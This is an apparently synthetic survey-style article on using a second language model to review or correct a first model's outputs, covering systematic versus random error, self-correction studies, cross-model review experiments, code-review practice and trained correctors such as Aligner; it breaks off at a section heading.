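# Correcting systematic errors in language model outputs with a second model, and the risk of shared bias

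## Systematic errors and what a separate corrector does

Some of what a large language model writes is wrong. A common remedy is to give the output to a second model, which confirms or changes it. The first model is the generator and the second is the corrector. The corrector can be a different model or a separate call to the same one. Some correctors only report faults or give a verdict, and leave the rewriting to another step. These are reviewers, though many researchers call them "verifiers".

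When one language model corrects another's output, the two have usually learned from much the same text, so the corrector may repeat the generator's mistakes or fail to catch them. How useful the corrector is therefore depends on what kinds of mistakes the generator makes and where the corrector's evidence comes from.

### Random and systematic error

Since the choice of each word involves chance, the same question put twice to the same model can bring two different answers. An error that turns up in one sample and not in the next is a random error, and it has a cheap cure: draw several samples and keep the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency. Take a yes-or-no question and five independent samples, each wrong with probability 0.2. The vote fails only when three or more samples are wrong:

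10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If a model has a 20% error rate and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five samples is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and a vote over eleven is wrong about 1.2% of the time. But if the model misreads the question the same way every time, the vote will be wrong however many samples are taken. This is a systematic error, one that recurs in the same direction on the same kind of input, so repeated sampling does not average it out.

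Random and systematic errors can produce the same accuracy score. A model with a 20% chance of error on every question scores 80%, and so does a model that always fails on the same fifth of the questions. A majority vote over five samples raises the first model's accuracy to about 94% but leaves the second's at 80%. Voting can also lower accuracy, because it amplifies whichever answer is already ahead. If each sample is wrong with probability 0.6, a vote of five is wrong 68% of the time. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), majority voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of 198 hard science problems for one small model and on 65.7% for another, even though average accuracy over the whole set rose slightly.

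Most real errors sit somewhere between the two extremes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N samples are really worth when their errors have an average correlation ρ:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between samples is ρ = 0.3, eight samples are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more samples cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. At ρ = 1, any number of samples is equivalent to one vote.

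Some measured cases come very close to ρ = 1. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave two models the profiles of real American survey respondents (race, gender, age, education, ideology, interest in politics) and asked for each person's vote in a presidential election. They ran every profile five times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same vote in all five runs for 99.3–99.6% of respondents, so taking the majority answer could change almost nothing. The error for the worst-predicted racial group was statistically the same with five runs as with one.

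Larger models do not clearly avoid this problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen samples per question on trivia and science questions and identified the errors in which every sample gave the same wrong answer. As model size increased, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while unanimous errors stayed level or rose slightly. A larger model is therefore wrong less often, but a larger share of its remaining errors cannot be corrected by voting among its samples.

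Reasoning, where the model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, also seems to make its errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing anything else. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were the same rose in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of competition maths problems. But the share of problems that the models mostly got wrong fell by a factor of 2.7, so reasoning is still well worth using.

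### A booking from 1 to 5 March

Suppose a client wants a program that counts the days of a booking. For a booking from 1 to 5 March, the generator's code subtracts the first date from the last and returns 4. The client expects 5, because they count both the first day and the last.

Subtracting the dates is the usual idiom, so a generator with this habit will write it in every sample, and a vote over five samples will return 4. The code runs and nothing in it looks broken. For a hotel that charges by the night, 4 would be the right answer, but it is wrong here because this client means something different by a day.

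"Bias" here means any consistent lean, which is broader than the everyday sense. The booking count is a coding bias. A similar bias appears in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), where models planned sequences of tool calls. In one setting, the same faulty plan won the vote again in a fresh run on 24 of 25 tasks. A factual bias is a wrong answer to a trivia question that recurs in all fifteen of Tan and colleagues' samples. A stylistic bias might be a habit of answering in bulleted lists when the user wanted a paragraph. Claude showed a social bias in the voter study. It placed men too far towards the Republicans and women too far towards the Democrats, so the gender gap among its simulated voters was about three times the real one. The overall vote share largely hid these errors, as it was never more than 3.1 points off, while errors for large groups reached 10.8 points.

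### Two forms of correction

In a generate-then-review pipeline, one call produces an output, a second reviews it, and a third may apply the fix. In their survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues describe the parts as a language model, a critic model that produces feedback, and a refine model that uses the feedback to repair the output. In the booking case, the reviewer would receive the client's request and the code, and would either approve the code or report that it leaves out a day. The pipeline requires no training, but it can correct a fault only if the reviewer spots it in that one output.

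Residual correction instead trains a model on pairs of original and corrected answers, so that it learns only the difference between them. From enough bookings, it would learn to add one. This suits systematic errors fairly well because, unlike random errors, they follow a pattern the model can learn. The risk is that the model applies the pattern where it doesn't belong, so a corrector that has learned to add one will also wrongly add one for the hotel.

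An early version for language models is the work of Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*. They left the generator as it was and trained a separate corrector "to make up the difference" between its draft and a good answer. In symbols, with x for the request, y₀ for the draft and y for the final output:

p(y | x) = Σ p₀(y₀ | x) · p_θ(y | y₀, x), summed over the possible drafts y₀

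The first factor is the probability that the generator writes that draft, and the second is the probability that the corrector turns it into y. Because the generator and corrector are separate models, the corrector can be much smaller than the generator, and a developer can train it without access to the generator's internals.

Welleck and colleagues had no written corrections to train on, so they made their own pairs. The generator writes many drafts for each training problem, and a value function scores them. The algorithm then pairs a worse draft with a better one for the same problem and trains the corrector to turn the first into the second. It picks pairs with probability proportional to exp(α · gain in value + β · similarity), which favors large improvements and small edits. The similarity term keeps the corrector repairing drafts instead of writing new answers. The algorithm then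 adds the corrector's outputs to the pool of drafts and repeats the cycle.

One test used grade-school word problems that the generator had to solve by writing a short Python program. A 1.3-billion-parameter generator got 8.57% right on its own, and adding a corrector of the same size raised that to 21.26%. In a problem about hours spent grooming dogs, for example, the generator's draft returned minutes, and the corrector added a line dividing by 60.

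When Welleck and colleagues let the corrector revise only the wrong drafts in the same experiment, the score was 24.22%, three points higher than when it revised every draft. The difference comes from right drafts that the corrector made wrong. Since only 8.57% of drafts were right to begin with, it must have spoiled about a third of them, while it repaired about 17% of the wrong ones. Revising every draft still raised the score because the generator was so weak. Aligner, a later system, applies residual correction to the helpfulness and safety of answers.

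### Opinion and external signal

The value function in that experiment ran the program and gave 1 if the output matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. This is an external signal, meaning evidence about an output that does not come from a model's judgment, such as a human label or the result of running the output. Much of the literature defines the term differently. Pan and colleagues, for example, count feedback from any other model as external. But a second model's verdict is still a model's judgment, and it can be wrong for the same reason as the first. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

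In the booking case, a second model's approval after reading the code is an opinion, whereas running the code shows that it in fact returns 4. We can tell that this result is wrong only if we also know that the client expects 5.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, where a model answers, reviews its answer and answers again with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Earlier papers had reported gains on the same tests, which Huang and colleagues attributed to using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% and GPT-3.5 to 89.7%. These gains are less impressive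 than they look, because a rule that keeps every correct answer cannot lower the score, and on multiple-choice questions even random guessing would raise it.

They attributed this to the models' inability to judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also asked whether the extra calls would have helped more if used differently. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a simple vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a later survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful self-correction using feedback from prompted models, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

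### Self-correction since 2025

Results from newer models weaken that conclusion. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the results across models. The largest gain was on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check, and a second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average while turning at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. Gains are smaller where checking is as hard as answering. On a set of expert-level exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but turned 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 1.3 percentage points.

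Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports less encouraging results from 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics and in 9 of 26 on causal inference. Even where average accuracy rose, revision could spoil many correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on the mathematics, correcting 381 answers and spoiling 44, but those 44 were 19% of the answers it had originally got right.

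Its starting score there was only 17%, oddly low for that model, possibly because the scoring script could not find some of its answers. Such a script looks for the final answer in the model's text and marks the answer wrong if it cannot find one. A second attempt that states the same answer more legibly then counts as a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated this effect from real changes of answer. Where unreadable answers were common, formatting accounted for more of the change in scores than content did. In a small check on two far larger models, formatting accounted for all of the apparent gains, which were as large as 27.5 points. A second attempt can also make a correct answer unreadable to the script, so some of the harm in older results may be due to formatting too. Any reported gain from a second pass needs to be checked for formatting effects before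 it counts as evidence of correction.

Reasoning models complicate the question because they already review their work before they answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models wrote after their first complete answer to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Over 90% of the later passes left that answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These passes made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

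That measurement misses any repair made before the first full answer, and such repairs do happen. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without reasoning training could recover from errors planted in their working. But they may not do so reliably. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. Across 14 models without reasoning training, success at correcting the error was on average 64.5% lower when it was in the model's own reply. Reasoning models showed little or no gap, and adding "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap for the others.

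If those models overlook errors in their own replies that they would catch in someone else's, a separate call that presents the output as someone else's work should help. Tsui's result supports this, but the planted errors overstate the benefit because many of them were not mistakes the model would have made. When Tsui presented models' own errors to them as outside text, they caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to recognise the mistakes. Li (2026), as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), suggests that correction gets harder as models improve, because weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose errors were deeper.

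## Having a second model review the output

The results of a generate-then-review pipeline depend largely on its setup. The steps, in order, are to freeze the generator's output, choose a reviewer, decide what the reviewer sees, ask for findings tied to particular places in the output, and apply the fix.

### Freezing the output

The second model should start only after the generator has finished. In *Review Beats Planning*, Miller (2026) compared this order with the reverse on 164 short Python problems, using a 14-billion-parameter code model and a 32-billion-parameter general model with a reasoning mode. The code model solved 78.0% of the problems on its own and 75.6% when it followed a plan written by the general model. It solved 87.8% when it wrote its code first and then fixed the bugs that the general model found.

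With the plans, the specialist failed 15 problems it had solved alone, often for mundane reasons. In seven, the plan suggested a library function that the specialist then used without importing. In another, the plan "corrected" a deliberately misspelled variable name. A reviewer, by contrast, can read the actual code and point to the faulty line.

The 9.8-point gain overstates the pipeline's benefit, though, because the larger model solved 84.1% by itself. The two models together scored 3.7 points higher than that, a difference of six problems.

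The draft should stay fixed until the review is over. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) logged the bugs that other models found in code Claude had already reviewed. The code had been edited between some of the reviews, so a few of the bugs Claude seemed to have missed were new. Saving the draft also lets a team count how often the review damaged a correct output.

### Same conversation, fresh session or another model

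The easiest way to review an output is to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation, but the model then reads its answer alongside the reasoning that led to it. A new session with the same model removes that reasoning, and a different model may also have different tendencies.

*Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2025) compared all three on 2,118 questions about social stereotypes. In one, a Hindu and a Mormon are touring a farm, and the question is which of them was looking for an animal to sacrifice. The text does not include this information, so the right answer is "unknown", as it is for every question in the test.

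"Intent-aware" means each step includes its purpose. The generator wrote out its reasoning, and the reviewer gave the answer one point each for sound logic, using all the relevant context and avoiding presumptions. An answer with fewer than three points went back to the generator with the critique, for up to three rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Generator | No review | Same conversation | Fresh GPT-3.5 | Fresh GPT-4o-mini | Fresh Llama-3-70B |
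|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.4 | 52.7 | 58.4 | 86.2 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.9 | 90.1 | 80.6 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.4 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 94.1 | 93.6 |

Each model reviewed its own answers better in a fresh session than in the same conversation, mostly because it flagged more of its errors. GPT-3.5 flagged 41% of its wrong answers in a fresh session, up from 18% in the same conversation, and Llama-3 flagged 80%, up from 55%. For example, GPT-4o-mini answered that the Hindu was looking for the animal, then gave that answer full marks in the same conversation and no marks in a fresh session. Voting over four answers changed no model's score by more than 1.2 points, as one would expect with a systematic error.

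Review by a different model helped little if the reviewer was heavily biased itself. GPT-3.5, the most biased of the three models, flagged about 30% of the wrong answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3, and its reviews raised their scores by less than three points. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3, which were about equally biased, each raised the other's score by more than 11 points.

These gains should be compared with the results of a simpler method. Without any reasoning or review, adding one line that asked for an unbiased answer brought GPT-3.5 to 65.3%, GPT-4o-mini to 91.1% and Llama-3 to 89.4%, so it makes sense to try that line before building a pipeline. The correct answer was also always "unknown", so a reviewer that objected to every named person would have appeared to work very well. Anantaprayoon and colleagues left out the benchmark's other questions, where the text does identify the person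 and such a reviewer would object to correct answers.

### Strong generators make errors that are harder to catch

A reviewer's ability to catch mistakes also depends on which model made them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text, all with known answers. Each model then judged answers from all 15. For each judgment, it saw the problem and one answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

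Reviewers accepted a larger share of wrong answers when the generator was stronger. A strong model's wrong answers tend to be on harder problems, but this does not seem to explain the result, because difficulty had no consistent effect on how often reviewers rejected wrong answers. Reviewers did reject more correct answers on harder problems.

A good reviewer can greatly improve the results of a weak generator. When GPT-4o filtered out the answers it judged wrong, the gap between Gemma2-9B and the three-times-larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%. With a strong generator, neither GPT-4o nor the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved the results much, so GPT-4o offered little advantage. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at reviewing answers too, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. The models in this study are now old, and the strongest reviewer was GPT-4o, so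 the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

### The cross-model review experiment

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of reviewers so far. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in all, including wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions.

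Song tried ten kinds of review. Four used Claude itself. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the request that had produced the artifact. Song ran every kind three times on every artifact, for a total of 900 sessions.

A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors. Precision is the share of findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

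F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The figures below are percentages. Song calculated F1 for each session and then averaged the scores, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the two before it.

| Reviewer | Session | Saw the request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | fresh | yes | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | fresh | no | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
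| Gemini 2.5 Pro | fresh | no | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Claude | fresh | no | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Claude | same conversation | yes | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | fresh | no | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | fresh | yes | 30.6 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | fresh | yes | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude | fresh | yes | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude | same conversation, second pass | yes | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

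The best outside reviewer scored 32.3 and Claude in a fresh session scored 28.6. The difference is not significant, but a sample of only 30 artifacts does not show that the two are equally good. Only a second pass in the same conversation differed significantly from a fresh Claude session, and it was worse.

Claude scored only 1.5 points higher in a fresh session than in the same conversation, and this difference was also not significant. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review*, had reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, but that result came from one of the three runs.

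Combining reviews from different models made more difference. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%), a gap of 14 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). That mixed pair was one of the luckier ones, since Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, but even the worst mixed pair (44.7%) found more errors than the best pair of Claude reviews. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

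The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using a different model. On the 29 artifacts where no call failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, while one review each from Claude and GPT-5.4 found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed many of the same errors. If they had caught errors independently, they would have found about 64% between them.

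The type of artifact also seemed to matter. On code, a fresh Claude session had an F1 of 40.7 and GPT-5.4 had 37.2. On tutorials, all six outside reviews scored higher than all four Claude reviews, with GPT-5.4 at 42.1 and a fresh Claude session at 24.5. Song did not test these differences for significance.

All of these numbers are provisional. The experiment has one author, one generator and texts in one language. Nobody checked the matching program by hand, and it can count a finding as correct when it has the right line but the wrong fault. The program also compares keywords with Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. Reports of real defects that nobody planted count as false alarms.

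The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output, which is another weakness. Song discarded one run after finding 92% of its descriptions word for word in the script that wrote the files, and nobody can verify the remaining runs.

Like Tsui's planted errors, these are not mistakes the model tends to make, so the experiment may understate how much a different model helps with systematic errors.

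### What the reviewer sees

Song's results weakly support withholding the original request from the reviewer. Without it, F1 rose by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Flash, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. These differences are also untested, and Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 if failed sessions count as zero. The reasoning is that a reviewer with a list of requirements may tick them off and overlook faults not on the list.

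But a reviewer can't detect some errors without seeing the request. In the booking case, the code subtracts two dates correctly, so a reviewer that sees only the code would find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reviewer needs the client's request, and that request has to make clear that the last day counts.

Results on Miller's second benchmark also support this. It has 378 Python problems, most with a one-line description and a single example, while the first benchmark gives detailed descriptions. Review raised the score from 67.5% to 69.8%, a gain of 2.3 points, compared with 9.8 on the first benchmark. The benchmarks may differ in other ways too, so this is suggestive at best. Miller also had the general model expand each short description with examples and edge cases before reviewing, and the score stayed at 69.8%. A model can only guess at what a short request leaves out, and the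 reviewer may well make the same guess as the generator.

The reviewer should probably see the request and the output, but not the conversation that produced the output. A team that can run two reviews could leave the request out of one of them.

Extra material can also make a model a worse reviewer. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review them. Each error contradicted something elsewhere in the paper. The models caught fewer errors when they received the figures along with the text, and they gave the papers higher scores.

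### Asking for located findings

A model asked for a general review will probably give a general appraisal. In Alharbi's audit, human reviewers' average scores ranged from 3.4 for clearly rejected papers to 6.8 for clearly accepted ones. The two models, reading only the text, scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2. The models caught 12.1% of the planted errors.

Adding an instruction to check the numbers in the abstract against the results, and the claims about figures against the images, raised the share of planted errors caught to 22.2%. This is a large gain from one added sentence, though the models still missed 78% of the errors. Alharbi used the instruction only on papers with planted errors, so the audit does not show whether it would also cause more false alarms on sound papers. Pixtral-Large also judged which errors the reviews had caught, but a human check of 63 of its judgments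 agreed with 92.1% of them.

A model told to find a mistake tends to assume there is one, so it may raise false alarms. If the prompt asks for the location of each finding and the reason for it, the findings can be checked one by one. Song's prompt asked for a line or paragraph, a description, an error type, a severity and a suggested fix. A quotation is also useful, because a program can search for it in the output. Half of the reviews that Alharbi's models wrote without access to the figures still described figures.

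Severity labels don't help much in deciding which findings to trust. In Song's experiment, outside reviewers labelled 70.0% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature in the artifact did not exist.

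### Applying the fix

In Miller's pipeline, the findings go back to the generator, which revises the output once. The quality of the findings seems to matter more than which model applies them. In the stereotype test, GPT-3.5 corrected 88% of the wrong answers that Llama-3 flagged, but only 57% of those that a fresh session of GPT-3.5 flagged.

A reviewer's findings can be wrong, so they need checking before the generator acts on them. paddo has Claude check every finding from the other models against the code, and Claude discards about one in four as wrong. This prevents needless edits, but it also lets the model that wrote the code reject criticism of its own work. If a bias caused Claude's error, the same bias may lead it to dismiss a correct finding about that error.

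More rounds help when each one brings new information. Miller added a loop that ran the code on the examples in the problem description and returned any error message to the specialist, up to three times. This raised the score from 87.8% to 90.2%. A second pass without new information did badly in Song's experiment, where the prompt only suggested that something might have been missed.

Repeated review can also go on almost indefinitely. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one proposed change at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

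### Current practice

Anthropic's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reviews its code. Claude writes about 90% of that code. Claude first runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session. Once the author proposes the change for merging, several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks those that pass by severity.

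A separate security review follows, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the change. A classifier then sets the number of human approvals required (zero, one or two) based on the change's risk, though changes to some parts of the code always need at least one. Anthropic employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly undo a change that goes wrong.

Anthropic also sells this kind of review. Its *Code Review* documentation describes agents that each look for a different class of problem, then a step that checks every candidate problem against how the code behaves. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), published when the product launched in March, said Anthropic runs the system on nearly every proposed change.

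From June to September 2026, the number of changes the Claude Code team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to undo fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and a team only undoes changes when it notices a fault. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports more direct evidence from internal tests on generating structured files, where a separate grader with a written rubric raised task success by up to 10 points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

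As paddo points out, every reviewer in this process is Claude, so the votes are not independent. In paddo's logs, another company's model reviewed changes after Claude and found at least one serious bug in 29 of 51 reviews. The bugs included a refund that the code counted twice and a file path that let one user read another's files. These numbers are rough, since 12 of the 29 reviews came from a single large change and Claude judged which bugs were real. The logs also include no repeat review by Claude for comparison, so some of the gain may come from reviewing the code a second time.

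In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, 47% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The figure does not distinguish agents that review in the same conversation from those that start afresh.

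At most of these organisations, people still check the agent's work. In the same survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. But only 22% said their organisations track the defects that get past review and reach production.

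## Training a corrector on the difference between original and corrected answers

A prompted reviewer checks every output from scratch, even when the generator has made the same mistake many times. A developer who has examples of the mistake and its correction can train a corrector on them instead. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed a corrector to make answers more helpful and less harmful without changing the generator. Developers of later correctors have either copied this design or deliberately departed from it.

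### Triples and the loss

Aligner learns from triples of a question x, an original answer y₀ and a corrected answer y_c. Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions and had open models from the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 families answer them. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrected answers, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. The remaining 23% are probably unchanged original answers, since the researchers kept any answer that already met their principles. They prompted GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat to make as few changes as possible. The finished dataset had 50,000 triples.

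Training adjusts the corrector's parameters θ to minimise this loss:

L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y_c | y₀, x)]

Here p_θ is the probability that the corrector writes the corrected answer given the question and the original answer, and E is the average over all triples. The loss gets smaller as that probability approaches 1. This is ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on chosen examples) with the original answer added to the prompt, which requires changing one line of code.

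The word "residual" comes from image-recognition networks in which each block adds its output to its input, so the block needs to learn only the change. Aligner instead writes the whole corrected answer word by word, so it also has to learn to copy the parts that stay the same.

### What the loss does for the combined system

The probability that the two models together produce y_c is the same sum that Welleck and colleagues used, here over the possible original answers y_k:

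p(y_c | x) = Σ p₀(y_k | x) · p_θ(y_c | y_k, x)

Suppose the generator writes the faulty booking code 95% of the time and the right code 5% of the time. If the corrector repairs the faulty code 80% of the time and leaves the right code unchanged 90% of the time, the system is right 80.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.805).

Nobody can compute this sum over every possible answer. But each term is at least zero, so the sum is at least as large as the single term for the original answer in the training set. Taking negative logarithms gives

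−log p(y_c | x) ≤ −log p_θ(y_c | y₀, x) − log p₀(y₀ | x)

The left side is the loss of the whole system. The first term on the right is Aligner's loss for that triple, and the second depends only on the generator. Lowering Aligner's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the system's loss.

The ceiling is too high to be useful if the generator would hardly ever write y₀, because the last term is then very large. Ji and colleagues trained on answers from small open models and then applied the corrector to GPT-4 and Claude 2, for which the formula gives almost no guarantee. Developers have to test whether a corrector also works on another generator.

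### Learning to copy first

Before training the corrector on corrections, Ji and colleagues run a warm-up that teaches it to copy the original answer. When training on corrections begins, the model already predicts the parts that stay the same, so it mostly learns from the places where the original and corrected answers differ. Without the warm-up, the model could lower its loss by ignoring the original answer and learning to answer the question from scratch.

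The experiments compared warm-up sets of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the 50,000 training triples. Sets of at least 10,000 examples (20%) gave the best results, but the exact best share was hard to determine.

The trained corrector varies how much it changes an answer, rather than simply copying or rewriting it. Ji and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in a 7-billion-parameter (7B) corrector that tracked how heavily it edited. Strengthening the pattern produced larger edits, and weakening it brought the output closer to a plain copy. The difference between copying and editing appeared mainly in the early layers, which suggests that the network sets how much to change before it determines the wording.

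### Results on eleven models

Ji and colleagues tested one 7B corrector on 11 generators, from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. All of these models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Judges compared each corrected answer with the original, and the score is a net win rate:

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

A score of 20% could mean that the corrected answer won 60% of comparisons and lost 40%. It does not mean answers became 20% better. The averages over the 11 generators were as follows.

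| Quality judged | Test set | Net win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Replies to emotional messages | 82.5 |
| Reasoning | Dialogue summaries | 55.2 |
| Helpfulness | BeaverTails (safety) | 27.6 |
| Helpfulness | HarmfulQA (safety) | 16.1 |
| Harmlessness | BeaverTails (safety) | 21.2 |
| Harmlessness | HarmfulQA (safety) | 26.4 |
| Honesty | TruthfulQA | 4.0 |

The paper gives two very different averages for "helpfulness". The abstract's 68.9% is the mean of the empathy and dialogue-summary rows. The 21.9% in the results section is the mean of the two helpfulness rows, so it is the better figure for helpfulness in the usual sense. Much of the larger average comes from more sympathetic answers. For example, when a parent complained that a daughter had watched forbidden videos, Alpaca-7B advised taking away her tablet, while the corrected answer first acknowledged the parent's anger and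 then suggested an honest conversation.

The corrector also made some models' answers worse, despite the average gains. On HarmfulQA, answers from three of the 11 generators became less helpful. Llama2-70B-Chat's two helpfulness scores were 5.2% and −6.6%, so its answers did not become more helpful overall. GPT-4's answers became slightly less honest (−1.2%).

Some of the gain may come from longer answers. The corrector more than tripled the average length of Claude 2's very short answers, and Claude 2 had the largest gains in helpfulness. It shortened the answers of the three Llama 2 models by about a quarter, and two of those models were among the three that became less helpful on HarmfulQA.

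GPT-4 first judged each pair of original and corrected answers and gave its reasons, and crowdworkers then checked its judgments. GPT-4 had also written much of the training data, so a corrector that picked up its preferences would score well. Anyone who writes corrections for training can pass on biases in the same way. In a separate blind test, scores from human judges were within four points of GPT-4's, but the test covered only four generators and a smaller corrector.

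### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner can't start until the generator has finished, so the user waits for a complete answer before seeing any of the corrected one. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects one sentence at a time instead. Each training example contains the question, the answer so far, the generator's next sentence and a corrected version of that sentence. The loss is the same as Aligner's, except that the corrector's input also includes the answer so far. GPT-4 and two large open models wrote the corrections.

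In use, the generator writes one sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the generator continues from the corrected text. The wait for the first word was a tenth of Aligner's.

Correcting each sentence as it is written leaves more of the work to the generator. For example, if the generator writes in a bill that a booking lasts 4 days and the corrector changes this to 5, the generator then calculates the price from 5. A corrector that receives the finished bill has to recalculate the price itself. In tests on competition mathematics with Llama3-70B-Instruct as the generator, a 2B sentence-by-sentence corrector raised accuracy about as much as a 70B Aligner-type corrector. However, the sentence-by-sentence corrector has to check each sentence before the rest of the answer exists, and it cannot go back to it later.

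The results on helpfulness and harmlessness are much less stable. With a 2B corrector on Llama2-70B-Chat, the net win rate for helpfulness was 63.2% after one round of correction, 76.1% after three and only 9.9% after ten. Lou and colleagues attribute the fall to answers becoming too long. The corrected answers were less harmless than the generator's in five of the first six rounds, but the net win rate for harmlessness rose to 36.0% in the seventh. The paper's headline gains, 41.2% for helpfulness and 36.0% for harmlessness, both come from the seventh round, which was the best for harmlessness.

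Lou and colleagues' comparison with Aligner on these qualities is also doubtful. The scores they give for Aligner, 21.3% and 7.2%, are identical to those Ji and colleagues published for a 2B corrector on HarmfulQA, but Lou and colleagues drew their questions from another source.

### Weighting the generator's words

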